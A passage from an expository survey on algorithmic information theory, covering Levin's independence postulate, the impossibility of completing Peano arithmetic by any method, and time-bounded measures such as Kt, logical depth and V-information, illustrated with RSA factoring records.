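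In 1984 Levin applied this to the whole universe. Physicists think the universe evolved under computable equations from a hot plasma in random motion, and that more randomness enters when people make observations. By 2013 Levin accepted that physics might adopt new tools, as it did with quantum amplitudes, which do not behave quite like probabilities. But he found it hard to expect a new tool that would provide information about mathematics.

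The inequalities are essential here because the induction needs every step to preserve independence when it acts on the results of earlier steps. It is not enough that coin flips alone are unlikely to produce Ω.

Levin concedes that an elementary source of such information is possible and proposes a postulate to rule it out, as physicists rule out engines that draw power from uniform heat. The comparison may be more than an analogy. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), which proves its own theorem against "information ex nihilo", notes that Ebtekar and Hutter (2025) treat one conservation result as a generalization of the second law of thermodynamics. The argument still assumes that the fundamental equations of physics are computable and that the initial state of the universe was random. If either assumption is false, the inequalities no longer guarantee anything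 about what follows.

The Church–Turing thesis is the more familiar claim of this sort. In its physical form, it holds that a program can simulate any function that a physical system computes. Levin argues that the independence postulate improves on it in four ways. First, the postulate applies only to information about mathematically defined strings, whereas the usual thesis is imprecise about which strings it covers, since coin flips produce uncomputable sequences. Second, the postulate works equally well for finite strings. The thesis doesn't restrict any string that people have actually seen, because all of them are finite and a program can quote any finite string. Third, the conservation inequalities support the postulate, while the usual case for the thesis is vague. Fourth, the thesis rules out only producing an uncomputable target itself, but the postulate rules out producing any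 string with significant information about the target. Levin regards this last difference as the most important, and it matters when a task has many acceptable answers, none of them singled out in advance.

### Machines and constants that would violate it

A hypercomputer is a hypothetical machine that solves problems no ordinary program can, the standard example being the halting problem. If someone built one, the postulate would be false. In 2004, a contributor to Foundations of Mathematics, a mailing list for logicians, remarked that such a discovery could have applications worth trillions of dollars. The philosopher Toby Ord replied, in *Re: On Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, that the machine might need some even more precious resource, such as "busy beaver time" or a special kind of black hole with the observer inside.

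Busy beaver time is the longest that any halting program of a given size can run. A machine that took this long to determine which n-bit programs halt would not violate the postulate, because instructions for finding its answer would have to include the date when the answer appears, and by the argument about Vereshchagin's list, that date takes about n bits to describe. The black hole is a more serious challenge to the postulate. In some proposals, an observer who falls in could receive, within a finite time, the signals of a computer that runs forever outside. If such a system existed and had a short address, it would be the kind of elementary source that Levin's postulate rules out.

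A physical constant could also give us information about halting if it had the same binary digits as Ω. A textbook could explain in a few pages how to measure it, and each further digit would give another bit about halting. Dmytro Taranovsky, in *On Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, asked how anyone could know that a constant had such digits. Taranovsky's example was 0#, a different uncomputable number from set theory, but the problem is the same for Ω. Physicists test a theory by comparing measurements with its predictions, and here nobody could compute the prediction. We could check only the digits of Ω that ordinary proofs and computations had already reached, and we would learn nothing new from them.

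Measuring a physical constant is also unlikely to test the postulate soon, because the measurements are too imprecise. Physicists know the best-measured constants to about a dozen decimal places, or 40 bits, while a few pages of instructions contain thousands of bits. Even if all 40 bits matched Ω, the match would fall well within the postulate's allowance of k + n + c and so would not refute it.

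Taranovsky did not share Levin's outlook and doubted that everything people do is computable. In Taranovsky's view, the search for axioms of set theory can fully succeed only if some of what people do is not computable.

The logician Stephen Simpson raised a more basic objection on the same list. In 2003 Martin Davis had posted a note from Levin, *message from Leonid Levin*, claiming that a certain task was impossible by any method. Simpson's reply, also titled *message from Leonid Levin*, argued that this could not be literally true, since the methods might include an oracle for the halting problem, a device that gives the right answers. Levin insisted in *Re: Message from Leonid Levin* that the claim was literal and covered even the Oracle at Delphi. But he would doubt anyone who claimed inside information about halting, just as one would doubt a stranger who claimed to know Levin's password.

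Simpson and Levin were answering different questions. Simpson is right about the mathematics, because everything about halting follows once an oracle is given. Levin was predicting that no such oracle exists. In *ASL Annual Meeting* (2003), Simpson had already agreed that using physical oracles to get around Gödel's incompleteness theorem seemed misguided, and he wanted to know precisely what Levin had proved beyond the known theorems.

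### What counts as physically obtainable

The most careful criticism comes from the logician Christopher Porter's *Mutual Information, the Independence Postulate, and Depth* (2015). Porter works with infinite sequences, for which the postulate becomes the claim that a physically obtainable sequence and a mathematically definable one have only finite mutual information. Porter accepts the vagueness of "mathematically definable" because Levin's argument needs only sequences computable from the halting sequence, such as Ω.

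"Physically obtainable" is harder to define. If it just means computable, the postulate is a theorem, because a computable sequence has only finite information about any other. If it means more than that, there has to be a principled reason to exclude sequences like Ω. People could in principle build a machine that displays approximations to Ω, and every digit would eventually be correct and stay correct. The reason would have to explain why the limit of the machine's output is not physically obtainable.

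The finite version has a partial answer. The postulate is about strings that can be located, and although the machine is easy to find, its display shows the right m digits only from a moment that takes about m bits to specify. This answer requires an address to give a time. "Whatever this display finally settles on" is a short description, and if it counted as an address, it would lead to unlimited information about halting. So the postulate has to be about states of the world at particular times. That is a natural reading of "located in the physical world", but Levin doesn't state it in either formulation.

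Porter also asks why we should accept Levin's measure of mutual information for infinite sequences. Levin has a reasonable reply, because the 1974 measure is the smallest extension of the finite one that obeys the conservation inequalities. If two sequences have infinite mutual information by this measure, they also do by every other such extension. A postulate that mutual information is always finite is therefore weakest when it uses Levin's measure.

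Porter observes that some people have argued seriously that hypercomputation is physically possible, and that a conclusion as strong as its impossibility "ought not come for free". This seems right. Levin's induction gives a reason to expect that nobody will build a hypercomputer, but anyone who already believes in uncomputable physics will reject the premise that every explanation ends in computable rules and chance. A research project described by the Templeton Foundation leaves open whether to accept the postulate outright, accept it provisionally as a stance that mathematicians take in practice, or reject it.

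Epstein finds that the postulate also conflicts with two ideas in the foundations of physics. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. If a laboratory measures the spins of m electrons, each equally likely to be up or down, the results in one branch will match the first m binary digits of Ω. The laboratory has a short address, so in that branch the postulate fails by almost m bits.

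With ordinary coin flips, the same event has probability 2^−m, and we can disregard it, as physicists disregard the chance that a broken vase will reassemble itself. Repeating the experiment makes a success more likely, but specifying which attempt succeeded then takes a long address. Epstein argues that in the many-worlds picture we cannot dismiss the improbable branch, because it exists. One could restore the bound by including in the address the m bits needed to specify the branch, but the people in that branch would not need those bits to find the results. Epstein thinks the simplest solution is to accept that the postulate fails in some branches.

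The other conflict is with constructor theory, in which David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto try to express all laws of physics as claims about which transformations are possible. In this theory, every rearrangement of a computer memory's possible contents is possible, including one that turns m zeros into the first m digits of Ω. Epstein sees a contradiction with the postulate. Asked whether the theory would incorporate the halting problem, Deutsch said no, because the problem arises only for infinite sets and physical systems are finite. Epstein replies that the postulate is a version of the halting problem for finite strings. But the contradiction is weaker than it looks, because in constructor theory a task is possible if no law forbids it, even if it never happens. A device that turned zeros into those digits would itself have to contain the digits, and constructor theory gives no method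 for finding such a device.

### Epstein's applications

Epstein has also used the postulate to draw conclusions about outliers in data, which are observations with much shorter descriptions than a probability model predicts. The difference, in bits, is the observation's randomness deficiency. A large set of strings with no outliers has to avoid every small, simply described region, and Epstein proves that such a set must have a lot of information about halting. By the postulate, such a set is hard to find in nature. *On the Existence of Anomalies* (Epstein, 2023) gives weather forecasts as an example of observations too complicated to treat as the output of an algorithm, and concludes that they too must contain outliers.

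Roughly, if the observations have an address of k bits, the largest deficiency among the first 2^n distinct ones is at least

n − 3K(n) − k − c

apart from logarithmic terms and a small allowance for the complexity of the model. This is informative only when n is well above k. With an address of just 32 bits, the length of a traditional internet address, one would need far more than 2^32 distinct observations, or about four billion, before the bound guaranteed a single outlier. It says little about data sets of ordinary size.

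Epstein also applies the postulate to choosing between explanations. Suppose that D is a set of descriptions of the environment, all consistent with what someone has observed, and give each description x the weight 2^−K(x). Epstein and Levin proved in 2011 that, unless D has a lot of information about halting, its simplest member has a large share of the total weight. By the postulate, no D with a short address has that much information about halting. A person who keeps only the simplest explanation therefore reduces the total weight by a factor of at most about 2^k, however many others there are.

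The postulate can also make a theory less relevant to practice. Algorithmic statistics studies how well simple models can account for individual strings, and much of its interest lies in strings that no simple model explains well. Such strings have a lot of information about the halting sequence. In *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024), Epstein, much of whose work grew out of algorithmic statistics, accepts that under the postulate the field does not study strings found in the physical world.

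## Completing Peano arithmetic by coin flips

Peano arithmetic is the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms are the rules of logic, some algebraic facts about addition and multiplication, and an infinite family of induction axioms. The induction axioms let one prove that every number has a property by showing that 0 has it and that if any number has it, so does the next. A short program can list all the axioms, and therefore all the theorems, so the theorems contain very little information. But many statements of arithmetic can be neither proved nor refuted from these axioms.

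On 8 September 1930, David Hilbert told a meeting of scientists and physicians in Königsberg that every mathematical problem is solvable (Smith, *David Hilbert's Radio Address*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* traces the problem back to Hilbert's address of 1900. For arithmetic, one version of the question is whether Peano arithmetic has a completion, a consistent extension that decides every statement in its language.

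Levin points out that the question has an easy answer when put that loosely. One can go through all statements in order and add each one unless it contradicts what is already there. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as everyone in this discussion assumes, the result is a completion. But no program can carry out this procedure, because a search for a contradiction may never end.

Peano arithmetic has many completions, but none is computable. This follows from Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931, which J. Barkley Rosser strengthened in 1936. *Peano Arithmetic and Π⁰₁-Classes* (Soare, 2016) gives the modern form: Peano arithmetic is incomplete, and so is every consistent extension of it whose axioms a program can generate.

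### Filling the gaps in a table

Levin works with an equivalent problem that is easier to analyse. Let u be the universal partial predicate, which takes a program and some data and returns the program's yes-or-no answer if it halts with one. If the program runs forever, u is undefined on that input. A total extension of u keeps all of u's answers and assigns yes or no to every input where u is undefined.

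No program can compute a total extension, for much the same reason that none can solve the halting problem. If a program computed such an extension U, someone could use it to write a second program that takes any program p and outputs the opposite of U's answer for p run on its own text. The second program's output on its own text would then contradict U's answer for that run.

Anyone with a completion of Peano arithmetic can compute a total extension. For each input, they check whether the completion includes the statement that the program halts on that input and answers yes. If the program halts, the steps of its run form a proof of the right answer in Peano arithmetic, so the completion has the right answer. If it never halts, either answer will do.

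Conversely, a total extension gives a completion of Peano arithmetic. For each statement of arithmetic in order, a program searches for a contradiction from the statement and from its negation, given the choices so far, and rejects whichever leads to one first. If the search never ends, the total extension still gives an answer, and either choice is consistent with the earlier ones. Stephan (2006), in *Martin-Löf random and PA-complete sets*, relies on the same equivalence.

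### When dice succeed

Coin flips don't help a program produce any particular infinite sequence. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that if a randomized program outputs some sequence with positive probability, an ordinary program can compute that sequence. If the probability is positive, some finite run of flips raises it above one half. An ordinary program with that run built in can simulate the ways the flips might continue and choose each bit by majority vote. No ordinary program can compute the halting sequence, so a randomized program outputs it with probability zero.

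Coin flips can succeed where every program fails if a task has many correct answers. For example, no program can print arbitrarily long strings that don't compress to half their length, but coin flips produce such strings almost every time. Levin observes that one can even design a formal theory with no computable completion that rolling dice will complete with 99% probability.

Incompressible strings give one such theory. Its basic statements describe an unspecified infinite sequence of bits: "bit 1 is a one", "bit 2 is a one" and so on. A program searches for strings x with K(x) < |x| − 7 and, for each one it finds, adds an axiom that the sequence does not begin with x. No computable sequence satisfies all the axioms, because the long prefixes of a computable sequence have very short programs. So no program can complete the theory.

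Suppose a coin flip decides each bit. The flips begin with a given x with probability 2^−|x|, which is less than 2^−7 · 2^−K(x) for every forbidden x. Since the values of 2^−K(x) add up to at most 1, the chance of breaking any axiom is below 2^−7, or one in 128. The flips therefore give a consistent completion more than 99% of the time. Barzdin proved an equivalent result in *Computability on probabilistic machines* (1969), and Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare found it independently in 1972.

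Tilings show the same gap between what programs can do and what is possible. Mathematicians have found finite sets of square tiles with coloured edges that can cover the plane with matching colours, but only in patterns no program can compute. Levin shows that rolling dice can produce such a tiling for some of these sets but not for others, though people usually take the lack of a program to mean that nobody could lay the tiles.

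Gödel's theorem therefore left open whether something other than a program could complete arithmetic, and Gödel hoped that something could. In the lecture text *The modern development of the foundations of mathematics* (1961), he observed that new axioms keep becoming evident to mathematicians although they do not follow from the old ones. He attributed this to grasping what the basic concepts mean, which he thought a machine could not imitate. In his view, every clearly posed yes-or-no question might eventually be solvable this way. He did not propose choosing axioms with dice, but the example of dice shows that the absence of an algorithm is not enough to refute him.

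### An argument that covers any method

Stephan proved that if a random infinite sequence can be used to compute a completion of Peano arithmetic, then it can also be used to compute the halting sequence. Random here means that the sequence's prefixes are all incompressible to within a constant. Coin flips produce such a sequence with probability one, but the probability that it can be used to compute the halting sequence is zero. The probability that it can be used to compute a completion is therefore also zero.

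The argument fails for completions in general because, as Andrei Muchnik noted, no single uncomputable sequence can be computed from every completion.

In *Forbidden Information*, which first appeared in 2002 and in a journal in 2013, Levin replaced computation with mutual information. Let ρ be the first n + K(n) binary digits of Ω, and let U be any total extension of u on n-bit inputs. Then

I(U:ρ) ≥ n − K(K(n)|n) − c

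The correction K(K(n)|n) grows no faster than about log log n, so U has nearly n bits of information about ρ. Levin compares ρ to a password. Many completions are acceptable, but all of them contain information about the same fixed string.

### A predicate that uses up its own extensions

The proof constructs a partial predicate P whose total extensions are all improbable. For n = 10, there are 1,024 inputs and 2^1024 possible tables of yes-or-no answers. Each table Q gets the weight 2^−K(Q|n). These weights add up to at most 1, and a program can approximate them from below.

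The program for P handles the inputs in order. At each input x, the tables that agree with all of P's earlier answers form two groups, those with a yes at x and those with a no. The program keeps a running total of the weight it has found so far in each group. When one group's total exceeds 2^−n, the program outputs the other group's answer at x, which eliminates the heavy group.

Every answer eliminates more than 2^−n of the total weight, which is at most 1, so P gives fewer than 2^n answers. There are 2^n inputs, so the program eventually reaches an input s where neither group ever becomes heavy enough, and it waits there forever. Each group at s has a weight of at most 2^−n, so all the tables that extend P have a combined weight of at most 2 · 2^−n.

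Someone who knows s can find out where P has answers and what they are, and so can recognise the tables that extend P. The weights of these tables still add up to at most 1 after each is multiplied by 2^(n−1). Knowing s therefore shortens the description of each table by about n bits, so each table contains about n bits of information about s.

The digits of Ω determine s. A self-delimiting program that runs P on a given n-bit input takes about n + K(n) bits, and a prefix of Ω of that length, up to an additive constant, determines which of these programs halt. Finally, P is one of the programs that u simulates, so every total extension of u contains a total extension of P. The theorem follows, with the small correction coming from weights that depend on n.

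*Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014) gives a similar proof in which the program initially leaves a set of inputs undefined, then defines its output on one of them whenever the surviving extensions become too probable.

### The odds for a randomized program

A randomized program therefore has almost no chance of filling the gaps in u on all n-bit inputs. Levin derives this from the conservation inequalities, which imply that the probability of gaining nearly n bits by luck is only about 2^−n.

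The construction of P also gives a direct proof. Up to a constant factor, no randomized program can output a table Q with probability above 2^−K(Q|n), and the tables that extend P have a total weight of at most 2 · 2^−n. So

probability of success ≤ c · 2^−n

where c depends on the program but not on n. The bound in Levin's corollary has an extra factor that grows slowly with n, but a footnote in the journal version mentions this simpler form. Jockusch and Soare had shown in 1972 that the probability tends to zero, without saying how fast.

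The bound can't be improved by much. As with the halting sequence, knowing how many n-bit inputs have answers is enough to find all the answers. A program can guess that number with n coin flips and assign "no" to the inputs without answers, so it succeeds with probability 2^−n.

Bienvenu and Porter found exactly how much choice a related task must offer for random guessing to succeed. Let J be a universal partial computable function whose values are whole numbers. The task is to name a number below q(n) that differs from J(n) for every n, where q is a computable bound that keeps growing. If the bound were always 2, there would be only one way to avoid each value of J, and the task would be as hard as completing Peano arithmetic.

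With q(n) = n², a random guess is wrong at n with probability at most 1/n², so the chance of getting every n from 2 onwards right is at least one half. With q(n) = n, the chance is zero, even for strategies cleverer than uniform guessing. A randomized strategy can succeed if the sum of 1/q(n) is finite. If the sum is infinite, every such strategy fails, and every solution has infinite information about Ω. This result generalizes Levin's theorem to several other families of objects, including infinite sequences in which every block of consecutive bits is hard to compress.

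### Information that nobody can extract

Levin's theorem seems to conflict with Muchnik's observation, since every completion has n bits of information about the first digits of Ω, yet some completions don't let anyone compute those digits. Laurent Bienvenu sharpened the conflict by noting that for some total extensions U, describing the first n digits of Ω takes about n bits even for someone who has U.

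Extracting the information is easy from the completion that fills every gap in u with a no. To find out whether a program halts, we can look up a modified version of it that answers yes when it halts. Other completions fill the gaps with a pattern of yeses and noes that hides where the gaps were.

I(U:ρ) measures how much U's shortest program helps in describing ρ, and that program also gives U's complexity. Levin shows that, given the table of answers on n-bit inputs and the table's complexity, one can compute how many of those inputs u answers, and from that number determine which programs halt. This may be impossible without the complexity.

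The table's complexity can itself amount to n bits of missing information. A table for n-bit inputs has 2^n entries, so its complexity can be about 2^n, a number that takes about n bits to write down. Bienvenu and Porter show that in the extreme cases, where Ω remains random even given the completion, the complexity must be at least 2^n divided by some power of n, because a much smaller number would have a shorter description.

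A closed system that started with such a completion in memory would have unlimited information about halting, but it might be unable to use that information to predict a single digit of Ω better than a coin flip. It could still answer every question of arithmetic consistently.

### The debate of 2003

When Levin spoke about these results at the annual meeting of the Association for Symbolic Logic in 2003, Simpson asked on the Foundations of Mathematics list whether they amounted to two well-known theorems. The first was that some theory with no computable completion has one that can be computed from random coin flips. The second was that Peano arithmetic has no completion that can be computed this way. Simpson later found both, with proofs, in the 1972 paper by Jockusch and Soare. He granted that Levin had refined them, and thought Levin had done an important service by bringing out their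 philosophical significance.

Simpson had also said that the 99% in Levin's abstract could be 100%, but soon took this back. If random choices of axioms succeeded with 100% probability, no finite set of choices could lead to a contradiction, because every finite set comes up with some positive probability. A program could then complete the theory by choosing the first axiom every time. The probability can therefore be as close to 100% as one likes, but can't reach it. Simpson's 100% is correct for a different claim, that for almost every sequence of flips, some program can compute a completion from it. The program may differ from one sequence to another, for example in how many initial flips it discards.

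Levin replied that he should have cited Jockusch and Soare, but that his article stated neither theorem. His own results were quantitative. At the time he bounded a randomized program's chance of success by n⁴/2^n, which for n = 100 is about one in 10^22. He added that nobody knew how to derive his theorem about information from its corollary about probability, and that he considered the theorem more relevant to his informal argument.

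Levin was right that the difference between the corollary and the theorem matters. The corollary is about randomized programs, and mathematicians do not choose axioms by flipping coins, so by itself it does not rule out Gödel's hope. The theorem applies to the completions themselves, however anyone obtains them.

### What the independence postulate adds

Levin proved that no combination of coin flips and computation has a realistic chance of filling in a large table. Concluding that no physical method works also requires accepting the independence postulate.

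Porter explains the argument by supposing that the process by which mathematicians come to accept new axioms would eventually produce a completion of Peano arithmetic. That completion would then be physically obtainable, so under the postulate it could have only finite information about Ω. But every completion has infinite information about Ω, so the process cannot produce one. Porter accepts the theorem and objects only to the postulate. Someone who believes that human insight gives access to uncomputable facts can accept Levin's mathematics and reject the conclusion.

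The postulate also limits what a finite source can do. Suppose directions to the source take k bits. The relevant digits of Ω can be defined in about log n bits, so the source can share at most about k + log n bits with them, plus a constant. It therefore cannot give consistent answers for all n-bit inputs once n is well above k. The same limit applies to a compact set of axioms as to a written table, because a program could compute the table from the axioms.

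Mathematicians, and AI systems that find proofs, can still derive new theorems from accepted axioms. No single open question is hopeless, because if neither a statement nor its negation follows from the axioms, either can be added without contradiction, and a coin flip can choose between them. New axioms may continue to become evident, as Gödel expected, and settle many questions, but the postulate rules out a process that would settle all of them.

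In the exchange with Simpson about oracles, Levin said that if the priestesses at Delphi tried to extend u to all strings of some reasonable length, he would expect their answers to conflict with u. Anyone could confirm such a conflict by running the programs until one halted with the opposite answer. If no conflict appeared, there would be no general way to tell whether the answers were right or the programs just needed to run longer.

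## Finding the private key from the public key

A sealed program that has to guess a random password fails because it lacks information, but a program that has to break an RSA key lacks only time. RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, lets anyone encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The owner picks two large primes, p and q, at random and publishes their product N = pq. The public key also includes a second number, usually 65,537. Anyone who has p and q can compute the private key in a fraction of a second.

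N determines p and q, because a number has only one factorization into primes. A short program can find them by trying every divisor from 2 upwards, so

K(p,q|N) ≤ c

where c is roughly the length of that program and is the same for every key. Multiplication recovers N from p and q, so N and the pair contain the same information up to a constant. For a 2,048-bit key, the mutual information between them is about 2,000 bits, which is all the information in the pair. By Levin's measure, someone who has read the public key has nothing left to learn about the private one.

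A sealed computer that starts with N therefore already has all the information it needs to find the private key. Unlike the password guesser, it can also tell when it has succeeded. Scientific American describes checking one recent factorization by dividing the number by the proposed factor on a calculator.

### The largest RSA number factored

The factoring record is RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number with 270 decimal digits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two prime factors and dates the factorization to 19 September 2026. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs), and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That equals about 1,100 GPUs running at once.

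Researchers measured the computation for earlier records in core-years, the work that one processor core does in a year. RSA-250, an 829-bit number that a French and American team factored in 2020, took about 2,700 core-years. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) divides this into 2,450 for sieving, which collects many small arithmetic relations, and 250 for solving the huge matrix that combines them. The team used tens of thousands of machines over a few months.

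There is no fixed exchange rate between GPU-years and core-years, but the method was the same in both cases. The number field sieve takes a time that grows roughly as

exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring RSA-896 takes between six and seven times as much work as factoring RSA-250, or around 18,000 core-years on 2020 hardware. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the three 2026 records (RSA-260, RSA-270 and RSA-896) to faster engineering, not new mathematics.

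The same site extrapolates that a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, is about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to factor than RSA-896. Based on the GPU time Weis's run took, that comes to about a trillion GPU-years. *New RSA number factored* uses a different formula and estimates that a 2,048-bit key is roughly 10^10 times harder to factor than RSA-260.

Ordinary hardware can factor much smaller numbers. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a program that runs an older method called the quadratic sieve entirely on GPUs, factored challenge numbers of 110 and 120 digits on consumer machines. It needed clusters of data-centre GPUs for numbers of 130 and 140 digits. In July 2026 it factored RSA-155, a 512-bit number that appears to be the largest ever factored with the quadratic sieve.

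### Nobody has proved that factoring is hard

These estimates assume that nobody finds a much better algorithm. Google DeepMind's AI agents have already found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys, though Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. Rumours circulated in late November 2026 that OpenAI or Anthropic had an algorithm that factors in polynomial time, with the number of steps growing no faster than a fixed power of the key's length. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation as of 25 November.

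A proof that factoring is hard would also settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. That question is still open, but models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP on 23 November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the result concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. No formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can compute it with a number of operations polynomial in the size of the table. The result has no direct implications for factoring.

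A quantum computer could factor in polynomial time with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, but existing machines are far too small. Many organizations have been moving from RSA to replacements they expected to resist quantum computers. Some of these replacements rely on the difficulty of two structured lattice problems, RingLWE and ModuleLWE. An AI then found a quantum algorithm that solves both in quasipolynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial time. Aaronson (2026) adds in *Now It Can Be Told* that the algorithm's constants seem to make it impractical even on a large quantum computer.

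The discovery added no information to the public keys in use. As with RSA, those keys already determined the private ones. People had misjudged how much work it takes to compute a private key from a public one, and a measure of information that ignores running time is the same however much work that takes.

### Program length plus the logarithm of time

Levin proposed a measure that does count time:

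Kt(x) = min ( |p| + log t )

The minimum is over all programs p that print x within t steps. One more bit of program counts as much as doubling the running time. As with ordinary complexity, there is a conditional version, in which the program gets N as input and N doesn't count toward its length.

For a 2,048-bit key, a program can contain p, which takes about 1,024 bits and almost no time to output. Trial division has a very short program, but it may need close to 2^1024 divisions, so the logarithm of its running time is also about 1,024. The number field sieve reduces that logarithm to above 100, but its program is long, probably thousands of bits even in a compact language. For a single key of this size, the program containing p may still have the lower total of length and log running time. The sieve has the lower total for long enough keys, because its program doesn't get longer as the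 key does.

The private key can also be found by combining leaked information with computation. Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 that the first half of p's bits are enough to find the rest quickly, so a leak of 512 bits can replace a trillion GPU-years of work.

Kt has its particular form because it measures how long a blind search takes. Levin published the method, now called universal search, in 1973. It works in phases, and in phase k it runs every self-delimiting program of up to k bits, giving a program of length L a total of 2^(k−L) steps. The values of 2^−L add up to at most 1, so the whole phase takes at most 2^k steps. A program that finds the factors and checks them in t steps will succeed once k reaches L + log t. Adding up all the phases until then gives less than

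4 · 2^L · t

steps, apart from the overhead of switching between programs. The time for universal search is thus about 2 to the power of Kt, where t includes the time for the check.

Universal search takes only 4 · 2^L times as long as the best factoring program, where L is that program's length in bits. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the key, so in this sense universal search is already an optimal algorithm for factoring, and for any other problem whose answers are easy to check. But it is impractical, because if the best program is 10,000 bits long, universal search takes more than 2^10000 times as long.

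A solution to P versus NP might not make private keys any easier to find, although Basu and Sabin (2026) write in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that it would endanger everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets. A proof that P and NP differ would endanger none of these. A proof that they are equal would mean that universal search already factors in polynomial time, but universal search is too slow for anyone to run, and the proof might not provide a faster method.

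### Logical depth

Kt combines length and time into one total, so a long program that runs quickly can have the same total as a short one that runs slowly. Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, treats length and time separately. In one common version, the depth of x at significance level s is the shortest running time of any program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest program that prints x.

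A string of ones is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A string of coin flips is also shallow, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself. A short program can print a deep string, but that program and any other nearly as short take a very long time to run.

The significance level s is necessary because the shortest program can be misleading. About one in 710 numbers near 2^1024 is prime, so specifying a random prime of that size by its position in the list of primes saves roughly 9 bits compared with writing it out. Finding the prime at that position would take an infeasible amount of computing, so if s were zero, an ordinary prime would count as deep. With s at 50 bits, a program that quotes the prime is short enough to be allowed, and it runs quickly, so the prime is shallow.

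The primes in a key are therefore shallow on their own. Given N, however, a program of constant length can compute p, and if factoring is as hard as it seems, every program for p that is nearly that short takes a very long time to run. A table of the prime factors of the first thousand odd numbers above 2^2048 would probably be deep even without any input. A short program defines it completely, but nobody could produce the table today.

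Bennett proved the slow growth law, a kind of counterpart to Levin's inequalities. Fast deterministic processing cannot turn a shallow string into a deep one, and fast processing with coin flips can do so only with small probability. A closed system can create depth, but only by running for a long time. A deep string may save other people that time, even though it gives them no information they couldn't have computed themselves.

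### What a limited observer can predict

Depth is a property of the string and does not take its reader into account. In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues defined predictive V-information, which measures how much one variable helps a particular class of observers predict another.

Let V be a class of predictors. A predictor f takes a value x and returns a probability distribution over the possible values of Y, written f[x]. It can also make a forecast without any data, written f[∅]. The class must let a predictor ignore its input, so if some f in V ever gives a certain forecast, then V also contains a predictor that always gives that forecast. Define

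H_V(Y) = min E[ log 1/f[∅](Y) ]

H_V(Y|X) = min E[ log 1/f[X](Y) ]

with both minima over the predictors in V (strictly speaking, the greatest lower bounds). These are the smallest average losses, in bits, that observers in the class can achieve without X and with it. The V-information from X to Y is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, I_V(X→Y) is the Shannon mutual information between X and Y. With a smaller class, processing X can increase I_V. Suppose X is a pair of fair coin flips, A and B, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Let V consist of logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs and convert the total to a probability. The best predictor in V always gives Y = 1 a probability of 50%, because whether A = 1 makes Y = 1 more or less likely depends entirely on B. I_V(X→Y) is therefore zero. Suppose a program then computes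 Z, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they agree. A logistic regression can predict Y from Z as accurately as we like, so I_V(Z→Y) is one bit, while the Shannon information about Y is one bit in both X and Z.

V-information cannot rise above Shannon information if the class contains the true marginal distribution of Y, meaning the actual frequencies of Y's values when X is unknown. To prove this, take the case without data first. For any forecast q, the average of log 1/q(Y) is at least H(Y), with equality when q is the true distribution. Since V contains that forecast, H_V(Y) = H(Y). With data, the same argument applies to each value x separately, so no predictor in V can have an average loss below H(Y|X), and H_V(Y|X) ≥ H(Y|X). Subtracting gives

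I_V(X→Y) ≤ H(Y) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y)

If a program then computes Z from X, the data-processing inequality extends this to

I_V(Z→Y) ≤ I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

provided the class of predictors for Z also contains the marginal. Computation can bring usable information up towards the Shannon limit, as in the example of the two flips, but never past it.

The condition is necessary. A forecaster who can only say "99% heads" or "99% tails" about a fair coin has an average loss of about 3.33 bits without data, whichever forecast they choose. If they see the result first, the loss falls to about 0.01 bits. The V-information is then about 3.3 bits, although a fair coin flip contains only one bit. The excess appears because the class contains no sensible forecast for someone who hasn't seen the result.

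### Equal information in two encodings

Multiplying two large random primes is easy, but factoring the product appears to be hard, so multiplication is a candidate one-way function. A one-way function f can be computed in polynomial time, but given f(x) for a random x, any polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces f(x). Negligible means that the chance falls faster than 1/n^c for every constant c as the input length n grows. Finzi and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also allows the algorithm to use coin flips and some helpful stored data for each n.

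A one-way permutation f also maps each n-bit string to a unique n-bit string. Suppose one machine stores a random string x and another stores f(x). Since f is computable, f(x) has no more information than x about any target, up to a constant, by Levin's deterministic inequality. A search through all n-bit inputs can also compute x from f(x), so the inequality holds in the other direction too. The two machines therefore have equal information about any target, up to a constant.

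Both machines now receive a random list r of positions in x and must decide whether x has an odd number of ones in those positions. The first machine can count the ones. Oded Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989 that no polynomial-time algorithm can answer from f(x) and r noticeably better than a coin flip. For observers limited to polynomial time, the first machine has one bit of V-information about the answer and the second has almost none. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) similarly distinguishes preserving information from discovering and using it efficiently.

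RSA encryption is a candidate for such a permutation. It raises x to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after division by N. If the second machine stores N and the encrypted string, and someone types in p and q, the machine can recover x at once. The factors contain almost no information about x, and since N already determined them, they add at most a constant to the information in the machine. So an external signal can be very useful to a system without increasing its information about the target.

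### Randomness from a short seed

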